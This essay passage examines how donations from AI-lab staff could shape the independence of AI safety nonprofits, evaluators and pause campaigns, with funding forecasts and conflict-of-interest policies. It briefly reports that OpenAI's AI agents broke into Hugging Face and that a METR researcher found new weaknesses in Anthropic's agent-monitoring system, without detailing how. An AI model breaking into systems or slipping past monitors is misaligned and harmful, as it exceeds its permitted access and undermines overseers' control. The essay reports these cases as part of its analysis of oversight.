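Karnofsky also argued for finding measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. This is reasonable for someone who thinks companies will refuse anything that does slow them down. But if many donors adopt this strategy, groups that think the companies must slow down will get less money, however good their work is.

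METR has kept publishing findings that the companies it reviews might not welcome. In March one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but judged the company's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment. This is good evidence that a reviewer can work closely with Anthropic and still criticise it, but weaker evidence about reviewers who take money from Anthropic's staff, because METR does not accept such money.

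### Disagreement among donors and other sources of money

Staff don't all think alike. Pho and Waldron found that the biggest political donors at OpenAI backed candidates whom the company's president was paying to defeat. Some Anthropic employees may already be funding groups that want a halt. The essay accepts this and claims only that staff share enough colleagues, advisers and financial interests for their gifts to lean the same way overall.

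Even a small minority of donors could matter a lot to small organisations, though. If a tenth of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matches went to AI safety, and 2% of that went to groups that want a halt, those groups would get about $150 million. PauseAI US's executive director, Holly Elmore, has said she does all of its fundraising herself. A few lab employees could transform a group of that size even if their colleagues sent the other 98% elsewhere.

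The wider safety community has also become more critical of Anthropic. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, a group that writes safety benchmarks for AI developers, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This suggests that lab donors and the people who assess labs don't all share one outlook. But such criticism could still make it harder for critics to raise money, because donors may be slower to support people who have publicly condemned their employer.

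Governments and other foundations pay for some of this work too. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation among its supporters, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Some of its other listed supporters have links to labs. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

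Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which helped it get started. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

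The argument is stronger about the future than the present. Coefficient's largest donors made most of their fortune from Facebook, so Redwood's current grant is not evidence that scrutiny of the labs already depends on lab valuations. We also can't tell from the investigation how lab donors react to criticism, because Anthropic's shareholders have little to lose from an inquiry into OpenAI.

### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

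Elmore has made the most direct accusation. According to Transformer, she says Coefficient won't fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

She has some reason to be suspicious. Karnofsky has ties to both organisations, and Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. But the couple have given up their personal stake, and Moskovitz wants Anthropic to slow down too.

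Coefficient could also have turned PauseAI US down for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Other effective altruists have criticised how the group behaves, and a funder might support its aim but doubt that its protests work. The accusation would be more convincing if Coefficient rejected well-run groups with the same aim while funding weaker ones that Anthropic liked, but a single refusal can't show such a pattern.

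Elmore has said PauseAI US has many funders despite the refusal, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She thinks the group is probably healthier for not relying on Coefficient. If she is right about the funders, money from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has probably helped pay for a campaign to halt frontier development. His shares evidently didn't prevent that, although he had been funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed.

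Other critics accuse the same network of doing too much to slow AI down. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists used political committees, philanthropies and research nonprofits to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Elmore's charge and Wang's can both be partly right, because a network could spend heavily on rules that would slow every lab and still avoid funding groups that want an outright halt.

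Groups campaigning to halt AI development also have to manage conflicts of interest. PauseAI plans to ask anyone who gives more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI. It expects to accept most of these gifts. Its main worry is that a donor's investments might lead PauseAI to campaign against one company, such as Anthropic, but not another, such as OpenAI.

### How fund managers could spread or concentrate the money

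Many staff won't choose recipients themselves. An adviser who works with major donors says most of the Anthropic employees he has talked to would rather find a fund manager they trust than judge charities one by one. They work long hours, and some have found it stressful when charities pitch to them directly. Hundreds of charities hope for their money, and each gains by approaching donors, but the charities would waste less effort overall if they all went through a few funds.

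Some donors already let other organisations direct their giving. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds devoted to particular causes. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services to large donors interested in AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's new kingmakers* predicts that the new AI millionaires will turn to a small group of such organisations.

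Suppose 100 employees each have $1 million to give to AI safety, and ten of them favour a halt. If all 100 choose their own recipients, groups seeking a halt get $10 million. Suppose instead that 80 of them, including eight of the ten, give through funds whose managers think these groups are slightly less useful than the last project they can afford. The groups then get only $2 million, from the two supporters who still give directly. This can happen even if the managers studied the matter carefully and disagreed with the eight donors only a little, because a project just below the funding cutoff gets nothing.

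Delegation could also help critics. If one manager opened a fund for groups that want a halt, the eight supporters could give through it, and the $10 million would be restored. A specialist might find promising critics whom a busy engineer would never hear about. A manager who holds no Anthropic shares can make grants that the company's staff would feel awkward making. But a manager who depends on Anthropic's staff for future donations has a reason not to offend them.

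One critic of relying on funds says the existing AI funds coordinate heavily, so giving them more donors would give a few dozen people even more power. He prefers the approach of the FTX Future Fund, which gave budgets to individual "regrantors" and let them choose the grants. If the 80 delegated donations in the example were split among 20 regrantors with $4 million each, and one of them favoured a halt, groups seeking a halt would get $6 million in all. However, some regrantors would probably waste money, and lab staff have little time to set up such a programme.

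Coefficient has acknowledged the problem. In October 2025 it said it held a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Berger said in July that he didn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", the Associated Press reports. Its role will depend largely on whether Anthropic's donors fund things Coefficient would not, or give it their money to manage.

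### What recipients will accept

METR has become stricter about money from lab staff. In an undated post, Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The rule it described in March 2026 still left room, at least on paper, for gifts from ordinary staff. It now tells donors that it can't accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" any frontier AI company's employees, according to METR's *Why donate?*

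Pooled funds may leave a gap in this rule. If an Anthropic engineer gives to a fund and its manager chooses METR, the engineer has not directed the grant. METR counts Longview's pooled funds among its supporters, and Longview is one of the advisers that lab staff are most likely to use. Such a grant would put some distance between METR and the engineer, but METR's budget could still depend on Anthropic's share price.

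METR also relies on AI companies for free use of their models, which it needs for much of its research. A company that disliked METR's findings could restrict this access, so refusing donations removes only part of a lab's influence.

Other groups have different rules:

- Epoch AI's *Support us* explains that the organisation, which tracks progress in AI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google.
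- SecureBio, which works on biological threats, asks some companies to cover the cost of assessing their models and accepts nothing from others. It discloses any payment and never lets payment depend on the results.
- Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case for paying evaluators fairly, as established industries do.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and personal gifts from their employees.
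- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab staff in March.

A published fee for a finished assessment may be safer than a donation. The public can see who paid and how much, and the evaluator has done the work whether or not the company likes the result. The recipient of a donation may soften its criticism in the hope of another one next year, even without discussing it with the donor.

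Refusing lab money protects a group's independence, but it can make the field as a whole less independent, because the groups that accept the money outgrow those that refuse it. Suppose two evaluators have budgets of $20 million each, and lab staff then offer the field $60 million. If one evaluator accepts it all and the other refuses, the share of their combined budget held by the one that refused falls from half to a fifth. The evaluator that refused may also struggle to hire. Barnes wrote that METR competes with the labs for researchers and that rising pay at AI companies makes this harder.

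### Forecasts and early figures

The essay's author made three forecasts for the next five years:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

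The author would admit being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The first forecast could easily come true. A funder of animal charities recently guessed that the AI safety field spends more than $500 million a year. Suppose other donors keep giving $500 million a year, and staff spend their $76 billion in pledges and matches evenly over ten years.

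| Share of staff money going to AI safety | Amount per year | Share of the field's funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $150 million | 23% |
| 5% | $380 million | 43% |
| 10% | $760 million | 60% |
| 30% | $2.3 billion | 82% |

Staff could pass the 40% mark by devoting less than 5% of their money to AI safety, and gifts from the founders would lower the share needed. A large fall in Anthropic's share price could prevent this, as could donors leaving their money in donor-advised funds.

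But passing 40% wouldn't settle the argument. If Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the field's money and outside sources 55%, the first forecast would be correct, but the funding half of the author's test for being wrong would also be met. People would also have to decide how to count grants from investors such as Tallinn, whose wealth comes partly from Anthropic and partly from elsewhere.

So far, the evidence is against the second forecast, at least in politics. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) write that groups that support AI regulation have become a major source of campaign money, while Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. But these groups promote some binding limits that Anthropic also wants. A better test would look only at funding for organisations that seek limits the company opposes.

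It would have to compare amounts as well as growth rates. A campaign that went from $1 million to $3 million a year while the field doubled from $500 million to $1 billion would have grown faster than the field but still have only 0.3% of the money.

METR's funding doesn't fit the pessimistic third forecast. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million altogether. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Even if donors pay that over three years, it comes to about $24 million a year.

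However, the forecast doesn't apply if METR finds substantial money outside the industry. METR refuses gifts from AI companies and their staff, so nearly all of its growth will fall under that exception, and no amount of growth could prove the forecast wrong. METR's success does show that donors will fund an evaluator that turns down lab money. But METR doesn't campaign for a halt, so its fundraising is weak evidence of how groups like PauseAI US will fare.
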